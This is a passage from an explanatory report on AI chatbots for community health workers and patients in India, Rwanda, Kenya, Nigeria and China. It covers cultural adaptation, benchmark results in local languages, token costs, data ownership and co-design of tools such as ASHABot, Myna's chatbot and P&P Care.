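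Ramjee and colleagues also warn that official guidelines may stress how easy and beneficial contraceptives are while playing down their side effects. One ASHA used the chatbot to reassure two women who feared that Antara, a contraceptive injection, would make them permanently infertile. She showed them its answer that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. Both came for the injection the next morning.

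This may well have been a good outcome, because the women had been worried about something the injection does not do. But the study does not record whether the ASHA told them about other side effects or other methods. The answer also carried unusual authority, since ASHABot's welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one ASHA explained her trust by saying that "whatever the government says is correct". If the handbooks did omit a drawback, few ASHAs would be likely to look for it.

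### Wording and localisation

When Myna's staff localised the chatbot, they had to decide how frank and how formal it should be. A health professional whom the study calls Dr Preeti asked for "aap", the respectful Hindi word for "you", instead of the familiar "tu". The chatbot had also written that a woman "puts" the contraceptive sponge into the vagina, and Dr Preeti wanted the Hindi word for "use" because "put" might seem too explicit. Her version is more polite but might be slightly less clear to a reader who has never seen a sponge.

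Khushi Baby's team also gave ASHABot a female persona and a name that means "a female friend of ASHAs", because a male presence could discourage talk about pregnancy and childcare.

The clearest failures at this point come from translation. A tester asked in Hinglish why she could not get pregnant, and the software translated this as a question about why a baby would not stop crying. Nobody intended a value judgement, but the woman got no answer. Such errors are probably less common in newer models.

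Local words can also both help and hinder people. Myna's testers used "abortion" for both abortions and miscarriages. Deva and colleagues write that this has reduced the stigma of choosing an abortion but made it harder to give medical advice, since the two can call for different care. A dictionary that had separate terms for the two would help the clinician, but it could also make a woman reveal whether she had an abortion or a miscarriage, which the shared word had let her keep private.

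### When to answer, and who reviews

Both charities preferred that their tools stay silent or refer the user elsewhere rather than give a risky answer. Penda's rules for red alerts reflect a similar choice. Myna told its chatbot not to prescribe drugs or recommend tests outright, and to stress that users should see a professional. The testers found this frustrating because they were asking a chatbot only for lack of anyone else to ask, and it sent them to a doctor. Myna kept the safety rule but began offering telephone or video consultations with its own doctors, so that the women had a professional they could consult.

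ASHABot follows a stricter rule and replies that it does not know if its documents contain no answer. It gave this reply to 264 clinical questions, about one in six, during a trial with 20 ASHAs from May to August 2024. The rule seems to have increased trust, because ASHAs liked that the chatbot said when it did not know.

The software then sent each unanswered question to several of 15 nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. At least three of them had to agree. GPT-4 combined their replies into one answer, or took the majority view if they disagreed, and sent that to the ASHA. Doctors on the research team approved whatever went into the permanent collection.

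ASHABot's designers gave local nurse-midwives a vote on its answers but not the conditions they needed to use it, so the government's handbooks settled nearly everything. The nurse-midwives agreed on answers to only 19 questions, and those answers took more than 58 hours on average, by which time most ASHAs had looked elsewhere. The nurse-midwives had little spare time and no pay for the extra work, and some ignored questions because they did not want colleagues to see that they lacked an answer.

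A vote would not always have produced better answers. One ASHA believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food, and her nurse-midwife agreed. ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, and Ramjee and colleagues judge that the chatbot was right. Local consensus is more reliable on how people speak, or what they can afford, than on how the body absorbs iron.

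Myna's own health staff reviewed the answers for accuracy and fit with the context. All of these reviewers were women with a diploma in gynaecology and obstetrics or more than ten years in the field. Two male developers made the changes. The women testing the tool could also rate answers, but they gave high marks so consistently that Myna learned little from the ratings, and none of them left comments. They may have hesitated to criticise a product that a charity was paying them to test. Myna learned more from their complaints in focus groups.

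### Where people disagreed about "culture"

Myna's logs give some idea of how often such judgements arose. The testers asked 2,118 questions from late December 2023 to mid-March 2024. Deva and colleagues classified 504 of these as requests for advice or an opinion and 68 as questions about norms and ethics. The largest group was 577 requests for basic facts, such as what a condom is. The final system used a preview version of GPT-4.

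It is unclear how many questions had a moral or social side. The number is surely more than 68, because the advice group includes a question from a woman who asked whether it was right to divorce a husband she no longer lived with. It is probably well below 572, the total for both groups, because the advice group also includes a question about which diseases make pregnancy unwise. Myna had also told the women which topics to write about, and all 18 participants listed in the study were married. Unmarried women, for whom contraception carries more stigma, might have asked different questions.

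The testers, health staff and developers tended to notice different problems. Testers wanted advice they could act on given their finances and family circumstances. Health staff paid more attention to respect, modesty and plain words. Developers improved the dictionary and the software's ability to interpret questions. Each of these is a reasonable view of what suits a culture, and a chatbot can satisfy one while failing another. For example, when a tester asked whether family planning was possible without money, the chatbot politely answered that it was but did not mention free government services.

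The chatbot handled the law inconsistently. When asked about the right age for a first sexual relationship, it said that the legal age is usually between 16 and 18, depending on the country, and is 18 in India. When asked whether a 15-year-old girl could use family planning, it recommended education first and then named condoms and pills, without mentioning the law. Deva and colleagues call this a critical gap, and Myna added more legal information. That information needs careful wording, because a warning that underage sex is illegal could frighten a girl away from a clinic when she needs protection or help.

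**Stigma.** The chatbot went along with some taboos and challenged others. It advised one tester to respect her relatives' discomfort with the word "sex" and to speak of "planning for children" instead. It told another that vasectomy does not make a man less masculine. Deva and colleagues propose that a chatbot should leave a harmless practice alone, present the evidence against a harmful one without insulting it, and suggest talking to a doctor and a community leader.

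The rule works well for ginger juice but badly for some social customs. Deva and colleagues list the belief that a woman is impure while she is menstruating. This belief may cause her no medical harm but still exclude her from the kitchen or the temple. A community leader who benefits from the custom is also poorly placed to judge it. Someone has to decide whether "harm" includes lost standing and freedom, because a medical document will not settle that.

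**Religion.** When asked whether family planning is acceptable in the Muslim community, the chatbot gave a friendly reply that listed sterilisation among the methods Islam permits. Muslim scholars disagree about permanent sterilisation, so the reply in effect took a side in a religious dispute. The chatbot did better when asked what to do if religion prohibits surgery. It accepted the premise, offered other methods and suggested consulting both a religious leader and a doctor.

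A chatbot with an Indian doctor's persona told the woman who asked about divorce to talk to her husband and consider counselling, and then to "listen to your heart". This resembles the individualist advice that Jeripity Venkata found in newer models with no system prompt. A single reply proves little, but it suggests that a persona can leave the underlying advice largely unchanged.

*OpenBloom* (Hua, Daruka et al., 2026) criticises Myna's chatbot for individualistic advice on contraception that ignored how families decide together. Deva and colleagues, some of whom work for Myna, also see neglecting the family as a failure, but they are committed to women's control over their own health. These positions lead to different answers for the newlywed, one that would help her and her relatives decide together and another that would help her resist them.

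Workshops in Latin America suggest that neither involving a patient's family nor leaving it out suits everyone. In *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), participants said that patients and their families make decisions together, and one said that clinics would not see older people who came alone. Others described relatives whose prejudice about HIV left a patient without support. The published version, *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world*, argues that culture is tied to economics, politics and local logistics, and that more training data may not be enough.

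### Surface and deep adaptation

Deva and colleagues borrow from public health the distinction between surface and deep adaptation, which Ken Resnicow and others drew in 1999. Surface adaptation changes what people can readily see or hear, such as language, pictures, food and clothing. Deep adaptation takes account of the values, beliefs, norms and pressures that affect what people do. A leaflet in Hindi with a picture of an Indian family is adapted on the surface. It is adapted more deeply if it also helps a woman whose mother-in-law controls the household money.

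Myna made a surface change when it added "Namaste" to the start of the chatbot's replies. A respectful greeting may well make a nervous user more willing to continue, and simple Hinglish determines whether she understands the answer. But the greeting comes from a template, and adding it didn't change the model, the documents or the safety rules behind the rest of the reply, or who chose them. It also gave users no more say over content, such as whether the chatbot discusses their in-laws.

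Even writing the whole prompt in another language does not reliably bring a model's answers closer to the values of that language's speakers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier work in which translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to the opinions of those languages' speakers. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, using the user's own language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the language of a prompt changed answers to political questions, but the direction of the change varied by topic and matched cultural groupings poorly.

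Inoffensive answers can also be shallow. Hua and colleagues asked 34 people, mostly university students in the United States, to try a program that turns articles on reproductive health into quiz questions. They mostly found the questions culturally acceptable, but many questions only rephrased the article or tested recall instead of making people think about stigma. These participants differ greatly from Myna's testers, so their reactions are only weak evidence of what women in Mumbai would think.

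Deep adaptation risks turning a norm about a group into an assumption about each member. *CCBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models notice cultural norms in health questions, includes the norm that a Chinese patient may leave the final decision to a senior relative. A chatbot that assumed this of every Chinese user would leave some women's decisions to relatives they had hoped to avoid.

Myna's chatbot could simply have asked the newlywed whether she wanted help talking to her family or wanted to keep her plans from them. But testers did not always welcome questions. When the chatbot asked a woman who could not conceive about her periods, weight and thyroid, she replied that she did not know anything and asked it to tell her the possible reasons.

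## How well do the tools serve speakers of local languages?

A chatbot cannot follow anyone's preferences if it misreads the question, as Myna's software did when it turned a question about infertility into one about a crying baby. The best recent models answer medical questions almost as well in several African languages as in English. But the small models that a clinic could run without the internet often fail in those languages, and even the best models lack many local facts.

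### The Rwandan benchmark

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) drew on questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. At workshops in December 2024, the workers learned to describe a patient, give the background and their own assessment, and end with a question for a clinician. Over the next three weeks, they recorded 7,143 such questions in Kinyarwanda in a phone app. Local nurses kept 5,609 and rejected recordings that were inaudible, badly structured or missing something a clinician would need. Linguists then corrected the software's transcripts and English translations.

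Five models answered the questions: Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open model specialised in medicine. Fourteen Rwandan general practitioners and six senior nurses also wrote answers. Six senior doctors rated the answers to a random sample of questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm, clarity and fit with conditions in Rwanda. They dropped 18 questions they could not agree on, leaving 506.

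Every model scored higher than the local clinicians on every measure. In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53, while Meditron scored lowest of the five at 3.99. Gemini-2's lead over the general practitioners averaged 0.83 points and ranged from 0.38 to 1.10.

The doctors rated 105 of the 506 questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output in Kinyarwanda was unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English, a small drop compared with their lead over the clinicians. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because the English and Kinyarwanda ratings covered different questions.

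The models also received unusually clean Kinyarwanda. The workers were told to record in a quiet place, the nurses threw out about a fifth of the recordings, and the linguists fixed the transcripts. A health worker who asks for help in a crowded house will have none of these advantages, so the loss in daily use is probably larger than 0.15.

### The raters' taste for long answers

The doctors who rated the answers seemed to like long, structured ones. Rutunda and colleagues suggest that this lowered the scores of the clinicians, who wrote briefly. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including what mattered.

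The Kenyan study *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 scenarios that Kenyan nurses had written in English to compare five models with 51 doctors, over half of whom had less than a year's experience. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek R1 to 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The doctors left out more critical information, averaging 2.58 on a scale where higher scores mean fewer omissions, while the models averaged 4.16 to 4.68.

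Some of that gap is surely real, because a longer answer has room for a second diagnosis or a danger sign. Raters also scored models and doctors about the same for avoiding unnecessary content, even though the models wrote more. But the doctors and models had different tasks. The doctors wrote as if advising a nurse, who already knows the basics, while each model was prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare. The study hid who wrote each answer, but length and layout may have revealed which were which. Pairs of raters also agreed with each other only slightly to moderately.

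The raters had no patients waiting, but Njeri's team in Nairobi has 10 to 12 minutes per patient, and a 1,015-word answer takes over four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Mwaniki and colleagues reply that nurses would consult a model mainly on hard cases, when the detail might also teach them something. They propose testing models that write in a style suited to nurses. Until someone does, these scores measure what senior doctors value in a written answer, which may differ from what the tools' users would value.

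### What newer tests have found

The models in both studies are now old, but a shortage of text still holds models back in African languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages for training models. African languages supply less than 0.5% of its documents, while Russian alone supplies 13.3%. The report also includes a 2025 baseline in which GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in 14 African languages across seven kinds of task.

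The best models have since improved on medical questions, but the improvement is uneven. *HealMed* (2026) tested models in nine languages on 1,000 medical questions and text exercises checked by bilingual experts. On the tasks with fixed answers, five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages. The gap was 26.8 points for the open model Qwen2.5-72B and 13.6 to 20.8 points for three models specialised in medicine. Several of the open models were a year or more older than the commercial ones, which may explain part of the difference.

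The results are worse for models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested five of them, plus one large Gemini model, on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. One question came from a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and wanted to stop the six-month treatment. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful. The small models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the large model's fell from 2.00 to 1.75. Llama 3.1 answered some Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language.

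The study used only 12 questions in each language, too few to rank the small models reliably. The raters also disagreed about harm, mainly over whether gibberish in an emergency counts as harmful. But the second rater, who worked separately, scored the small models at 0.18 and the large one at 2.00, so the main result does not depend on one person's judgement.

A clinic that runs its own small model avoids forced updates and can work without a connection, but in Hausa it would currently lose most of the quality that makes the tool useful. The two medical models did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, probably because their extra medical training was in English.

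### Missing words and missing facts

A model can fail a Yoruba speaker because it handles Yoruba badly or because it lacks the fact in any language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by asking eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, 100 questions about official statistics, such as the fertility rate. Each question came in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and in versions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States.

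In English, the models averaged about 50% on questions about Britain and the United States but only 20% on questions about Nigeria. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the other two countries, so language mattered most for the countries where the models scored higher in English. Letting the models reply in English to questions in the Nigerian languages changed their average scores by less than two points, so trouble with writing Yoruba or Igbo does not explain the low scores.

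These questions are narrow, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey. A nurse rarely needs the national fertility rate, and a tool could retrieve it. In English-only tests on all 54 African countries, one of the strongest models scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics but 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues also cite an earlier test of everyday African culture in which language was the bigger obstacle. So an implementer should find out whether a model lacks the information or has trouble with the language. Better translation can help if the model has the information, but a clinic's opening hours or drug stocks have to come from local documents.

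AfriMed-QA tests a related kind of local knowledge. Google Research describes it as about 15,000 medical questions and answers from across Africa, all in English. Larger models did better on it, which is a problem for clinics that can only run small ones. A high score would show that a model can handle African medical questions in English, but it would be little evidence of how well the model can answer a patient who asks in Hausa.

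### South Asian languages

The recent evidence for South Asia is thinner. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a maternal health chatbot for India that runs on GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. They turned 150 patient profiles written by experts into questions in English, Hindi and Assamese. The chatbot missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. In another five English cases, six Hindi and three Assamese, it recognised an emergency as urgent but recommended care the same day instead of at once. The total number of these errors was similar across the three languages (five, seven and six), but missed emergencies, the more dangerous kind, were most common in Assamese. The numbers are too small to be sure of either pattern.

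In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses*, Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues (2026) had gynaecologists rate three older chatbots' answers to pregnancy questions and concluded that both the chatbot and the language of the question mattered. Oladimeji and colleagues cite IndicSafe, a test in 12 South Asian languages in which models' safety behaviour agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

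Some tests in these languages are machine-translated. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which tests factual knowledge in 19 Indian languages, used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate its questions. Machine translation is affordable, but it can distort scores. When *HealMed*'s experts corrected machine-translated questions, the models' accuracy rose or fell by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu.

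### Why some languages cost more

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Developers compile the list of possible tokens from large amounts of text, much of it English, so a common English word such as "fever" is usually one token, while a Kinyarwanda word may need several. They charge by the token, and each token in an answer takes time to produce, so the same answer can cost more and take longer in Kinyarwanda than in English.

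In the Rwandan benchmark, answers in Kinyarwanda averaged 1,173 tokens, 30% more than the 905 in English, although the number of words was similar. The average price per answer was $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda and $0.0035 in English.

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compared more languages by running translations of the same sentences through 11 tokenizers. The table shows the results for GPT-5's tokenizer and the yearly bill for a hypothetical health service that handles 200,000 long exchanges a month.

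| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $51,147 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | $69,081 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | $78,612 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | $96,128 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | $376,678 |

Somide's figure for Kinyarwanda is well above the 30% in the Rwandan benchmark, but the two studies used different texts and mixes of tokenizers. Somide also warns that counts per word can mislead for Kinyarwanda, which packs several elements into one word. For Amharic, which has its own script, the ratio depends heavily on the model, falling from 7.36 to 2.47 with the tokenizer of Google's open Gemma 4.

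For a national service, however, tokens can be a minor expense. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question each working day, 250 days a year, they would ask 15 million questions a year.

- **Answering:** 15 million × $0.0044 = $66,000. In English, the same answers would cost $52,500.
- **Checking:** the study paid doctors $9.17 per assessment. At a tenth of that rate, 15 million × $0.917 = about $13.8 million.

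So checking every answer would cost about 200 times as much as producing it, even if the checkers were paid far less than the study's doctors. Using Kinyarwanda adds far less to the cost, at $13,500 for the whole country.

A ministry could check a random sample instead. Reviewing one answer in 1,000 at the full rate would cost about $138,000 a year. This would catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. A dangerous error that occurred once in 10,000 answers would happen 1,500 times a year, but the sample would contain only one or two of them.

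Rutunda and colleagues therefore want software to judge the answers, but its judgments may be less reliable outside English. In *HealMed*, an AI judge gave lower scores on the expert-corrected questions than on the raw machine translations in 18 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because it favoured literal wording. Kinyarwanda speakers would still have to check the software's judgments.

### Speech, dialect and mixed language

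Voice can help people who have difficulty reading or typing use a tool, but it adds a transcription step that can fail. In a Rwandan trial described in PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, the health worker's phone records the visit, software transcribes the speech, and a model gives advice based on the transcript. No linguist corrects errors such as a misheard drug name before the advice appears.

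Models have trouble with dialect even in a language they handle well. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) tested two small models on the same 20 cases in different kinds of English. Llama 3.1 diagnosed 80% correctly in standard English, 65% in Nigerian Pidgin and 60% in English with Yoruba features. NatLAS fell from 85% to 55% in Pidgin. With only 20 cases, these drops amount to between three and six patients. In *NaijaFacts*, the models' scores fell by less than 3 points on average in Pidgin, probably because so much of it resembles English. A model can evidently answer a factual question in Pidgin but still have trouble with a patient's account of symptoms.

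Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Myna's users wrote in Hinglish, and Jha and colleagues report that real questions to their platform were often short, incomplete and in mixed languages. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that Kenyan consultations also mix languages, although their test was only in English.

Natural examples of code-mixed text are hard to obtain, so researchers sometimes create them. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses synthetic Hinglish because real questions and answers could not be obtained. Its 2,242 items are Hindi sentences with some nouns and verbs replaced by English ones from a dictionary. This method keeps Hindi grammar intact, but it cannot reproduce the spellings and half-finished sentences of a worried person typing on a phone. A good score on such text is therefore weak evidence that a tool will understand Myna's users.

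Small differences in typing can affect automated medical advice. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a small program that rates how urgently a Kinyarwanda speaker needs care. A single typing error changed the urgency rating for 21% of messages, and a change in capitalization changed it for 31.5%. No patient has used this program, and it is much simpler than an LLM, but any implementer could easily repeat the test.

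### Translate first or answer directly?

An implementer can translate each question into English and the answer back, as Myna did. Grand Challenges' *Unleashing the Benefits of Large Language Models (LLMs) to Low-Resource Languages* describes a Rwandan project that paired a translation program with GPT-4 because training a Kinyarwanda model would cost too much. Alternatively, an implementer can use one model that reads and answers in the user's language.

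The case for translation depends heavily on which tool is used. In the Rwandan benchmark, linguists left only 586 of the local translation program's 2,784 translations unchanged, or 21%. The team then switched to GPT-4o for the remaining translations, and the linguists left 2,711 of those unchanged, or about 96%. Reviewers may check fluent text less closely, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

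A model that translates Kinyarwanda this well can probably also answer in it, which weakens the reason for translating. Rutunda and colleagues think the loss of 0.15 points will often be acceptable because it avoids the delay and cost of translation. The small models in the Hausa study, however, were competent in English and nearly useless in Hausa, so translation could make them usable if the clinic has a reliable translator that also works offline.

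Answers translated back into a patient's language may sound unnatural. Bayizere first built a collection of patients' phrases with machine translation. A Kinyarwanda speaker found the phrases grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. They followed English sentence structure, sounded clinical and lacked everyday borrowed words such as "malaria", "pressure" and "sugar". A patient might understand an answer in that style but feel that it was meant for someone else.

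Implementers can also combine the two methods. Jha and colleagues' chatbot searches its medical documents with the user's original words, so a bad translation cannot harm the search. The chatbot uses an English translation only for some later steps, including one of its safety checks.

### A tutor that works in English

Schools may not teach in the local language. English is the official language of schooling in Sierra Leone, though most children speak Krio, Temne, Mende or another language at home. A pupil using an AI maths tutor in English has to read the problem, explain her reasoning and understand hints in a language she is still learning.

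Suppose a problem reads: "Musa has 12 mangoes, which is 3 fewer than Fatu has. How many does Fatu have?" The answer is 15. A pupil who recognises "fewer" but cannot follow the rest of the sentence may subtract and answer 9. If the tutor treats this as an arithmetic mistake, it will give her more subtraction to practise when she needs the sentence explained. Guided Learning's questions would also give her more English to read. Sharing tablets, as pupils do in Port Loko, may help, because two pupils can talk a problem through in Temne or Krio before one of them types.

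Tutoring in the home language is not yet an easy alternative. Azime and colleagues compared models on maths problems in English and 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 92.8 in English and averaged 67.5 in the African languages, while GPT-4.1 scored 82.4 and 59.9. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps, but the comparison did not include Krio or Temne.

Not every family would want a tutor that teaches in Temne. Examinations and many jobs require English, so parents may see such a tutor as a step backward, while a struggling pupil may be relieved to have one. Rwandan clinicians were similarly split when they could choose how to answer the health workers: general practitioners preferred English, probably because they had trained in it, and nurses preferred Kinyarwanda. A tutor could respect both wishes by setting the problem in English and explaining it in whichever language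 the pupil chooses.

### Who collects the data, and who owns it

Better tools need more text and speech from the people who use these languages. Companies gather some of it from the web, and universities, local firms and volunteer networks collect much of the rest. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote the questions for *NaijaFacts*, working with staff from Amazon's cloud business. In Rwanda, a local company, Digital Umuganda, built the app and the speech software, and the Gates Foundation paid for the study.

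Sentences from speakers themselves are the scarce part of language data. Bayizere's original plan called for a million examples, which software produced in 130 seconds by recombining 184 phrases. The examples did not meet the project's own quality rules, and the later collection of 165 phrases still needs 2,835 more to pass the rule on variety. A funder that pays for data by the row could therefore spend a lot and get very little new language.

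People who supply the sentences are not always paid for them. The Rwandan health workers each recorded about 70 questions without direct pay, though they received travel costs and smartphones. Nurses earned about $0.48 for each recording they sorted, and linguists about $1.13 for each one they reviewed.

A dataset's licence sets out who may use the data and for what. An open licence lets anyone build on the data. AfriMed-QA is open, and Google used it to help train MedGemma, a medical model that others can download. This helps African developers too, but the benefit does not reach everyone. In the Hausa study, the small version of MedGemma did not answer most questions.

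A non-commercial licence keeps local companies, as well as foreign ones, from profiting. Bayizere, who works in Kigali, ruled out one collection of Kinyarwanda news text because it had such a licence, and another because its owners had stated no licence.

Community licences are meant to set different terms for different users. Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, drafted by African legal researchers, people in developing countries get easier terms, and users in richer countries are expected to return some benefit. For example, a start-up in Kigali might use a set of recordings for free, while a foreign company that wanted them for a paid transcription service would contribute money, equipment or improved data.

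The Rwandan team published 524 of the questions and gave the full collection to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, an arm of the health ministry, which controls access to it. Researchers who want access must pass an assessment of "fair value exchange", meant to ensure that the people who produced the data benefit from its use. Rutunda and colleagues designed this arrangement to follow the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics).

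Such arrangements are hard to enforce. A model contains no list of the sentences it was trained on, so a community may never learn that a company broke the terms. Tighter control can also hurt speakers, because developers who find the conditions too demanding may leave their language out. Someone also has to act for the community. The "stakeholders" who assess requests for the Rwandan data are unnamed, and may not include any of the 101 health workers who recorded it.

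## What does taking part in design change?

The Rwandan health workers who recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, without direct pay, helped make a benchmark, but senior doctors judged the answers. Co-design, in which intended users help define the problem and shape the tool, offers people a larger role, though how much larger depends on what they can decide.

### From being consulted to holding a veto

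Researchers still use the scale that Sherry Arnstein set out in *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. The ladder's eight rungs are ordered by how much power residents have over the result. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for a clinic's chatbot.

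| Rung | What residents do | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan | Patients pose for the launch photographs |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct them | Staff teach patients to trust AI |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials have decided | A poster announces the chatbot |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | A survey asks what patients want |
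| 5. Placation | Advise from a few seats on a board | Two patients join a committee of twelve |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone | Clinic and patients' group must both approve the system prompt |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the votes, or a veto | The patients' group can block a release |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | The patients' group employs the developers |

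On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the first two rungs are non-participation and the next three are tokenism, because someone other than the citizens makes the decisions on all five. Citizens begin to have power at the sixth rung, partnership.

In Philadelphia, the city wrote an application of more than 400 pages and hastily called a meeting to get community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest instead, then rewrote the section on participation. The residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and a form of veto. The city council kept the final say, but no plan could go to it until the organisation had reviewed the plan and settled any differences with the city.

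The ladder measures who decides, not how good a tool is, and consultation can still improve a programme. Planners in Denver saw that local shops overcharged poor residents and proposed lessons in spending money wisely. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead, which was probably a much better use of the money, although the residents had gained no new power.

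By this measure, Myna only consulted the women who tested its chatbot. ASHABot's nurse-midwives stood higher because they had a vote on its answers.

### A chatbot built by role-play

P&P Care (Population Medicine and Public Health) is a Chinese primary care chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Starting in September 2024, Li, Li and colleagues designed it with 12 patients, 8 caregivers and 16 health workers in Beijing (*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, 2026).

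Residents and researchers first tried three existing Chinese health chatbots together, then swapped roles. Engineers and doctors played patients who read poorly and struggled to describe their symptoms. Residents played researchers and designers, criticised the prototypes and said how they would judge a good consultation. Li and colleagues hoped the swap would keep the experts from dominating.

The clearest result of taking part in design was a set of tutorial videos. In *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the team recalls an older woman who was less afraid of the AI being wrong than of not knowing how to begin. The team made a video on starting a conversation, then others on ending one, managing time and steering the content. Residents wanted very short videos, so none runs longer than 30 seconds. Of the 36 residents and health workers, 34 preferred to pick videos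 in any order, and the team dropped the fixed sequence.

Residents also influenced how the team measured success. When asked what they would value in a health chatbot, they said a consultation should last as long as the patient expects and the exchanges should be clear and brief. The team used both as outcomes in the trial.

Other changes came from watching people use the chatbot. In a pilot with 20 patients in Beijing, 12 preferred speaking to typing, so the engineers added live transcription. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of ten pilot users finished a consultation, because the connection kept failing. The engineers made the chatbot send shorter replies over slow connections, store some material on the phone and wait longer before timing out. The revised chatbot completed 98% of consultations in a simulation of very poor connections.

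Any competent field test would have exposed the network problem, even without co-design. The woman's worry about starting a conversation was easier to miss, because someone who never starts one leaves no record for engineers to find.

### What the P&P Care trial compared

Li and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 11 provinces in March 2025 and analysed 2,113 participants, 59% of them rural. All participants used P&P Care and recalled their symptoms before the consultation. Some were randomly assigned to receive the tutorials as well.

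The main outcome was participants' awareness of their own health needs. Assessors scored this from the conversation without knowing which group the participant was in. Participants also rated their own awareness and the chatbot's usefulness.

| Score out of 5 | With tutorials | Without | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of health needs (assessors) | 2.95 | 2.34 | 0.54 |
| Length suited the patient (assessors) | 3.93 | 3.48 | 0.45 |
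| Chatbot's usefulness (participants) | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.14 |
| Awareness of health needs (participants) | 3.79 | 3.72 | 0.06 |

The assessors saw a substantial gain in awareness, but the participants noticed almost none. Li and colleagues conclude that people judge their own understanding poorly and that the tutorials brought their self-ratings closer to the truth. Alternatively, the tutorials may have taught people to hold the kind of conversation that scores well. Conversations in the tutorial group were about 22% longer, which gave assessors more signs of awareness to find. The assessors also came from the panel that had helped refine the chatbot. I think the trial is good evidence that the tutorials improved conversations, but weaker evidence that people understood their health better.

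Awareness rose twice as much among people aged 40 or over (0.76 points) as among younger people (0.38), which fits the older woman's worry. It rose less among rural participants (0.53) than among urban ones (0.73).

Li and colleagues also compared P&P Care with 110 recorded consultations in ordinary clinics. For diagnosis, the chatbot with tutorials scored 4.13 and the clinicians 2.86. But patients were not randomly assigned to the chatbot or the clinicians. In 39% of the recorded visits, the clinician also physically examined the patient, which counts for little in a score based on a transcript.

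Both groups in the trial used the same co-designed chatbot, so the result cannot show that co-design made it better than a chatbot built without residents. It does show that the tutorial, which the residents prompted, was worth building, though an experienced designer might have thought of one anyway.

### PreA and the four-minute consultation

An overlapping team built PreA, short for "pre-assessment", on the same OpenAI model. Many Chinese patients go to a hospital specialist without a referral. While they wait, the patient or a relative answers PreA's questions on a phone. Before the patient comes in, the specialist reads a report written by PreA with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

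Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* that 120 patients and caregivers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces helped refine the chatbot, PreA, largely by trying to make it go wrong. The team used their feedback to set a target of eight to ten exchanges per patient. Primary care doctors wanted PreA to cover several specialties at once and suggested which questions to ask, which roughly halved the time it took in pilot tests. Specialists wanted the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Participants also said that time and coordination between doctors were critical in busy hospitals, and the team chose the trial's main outcomes to reflect this.

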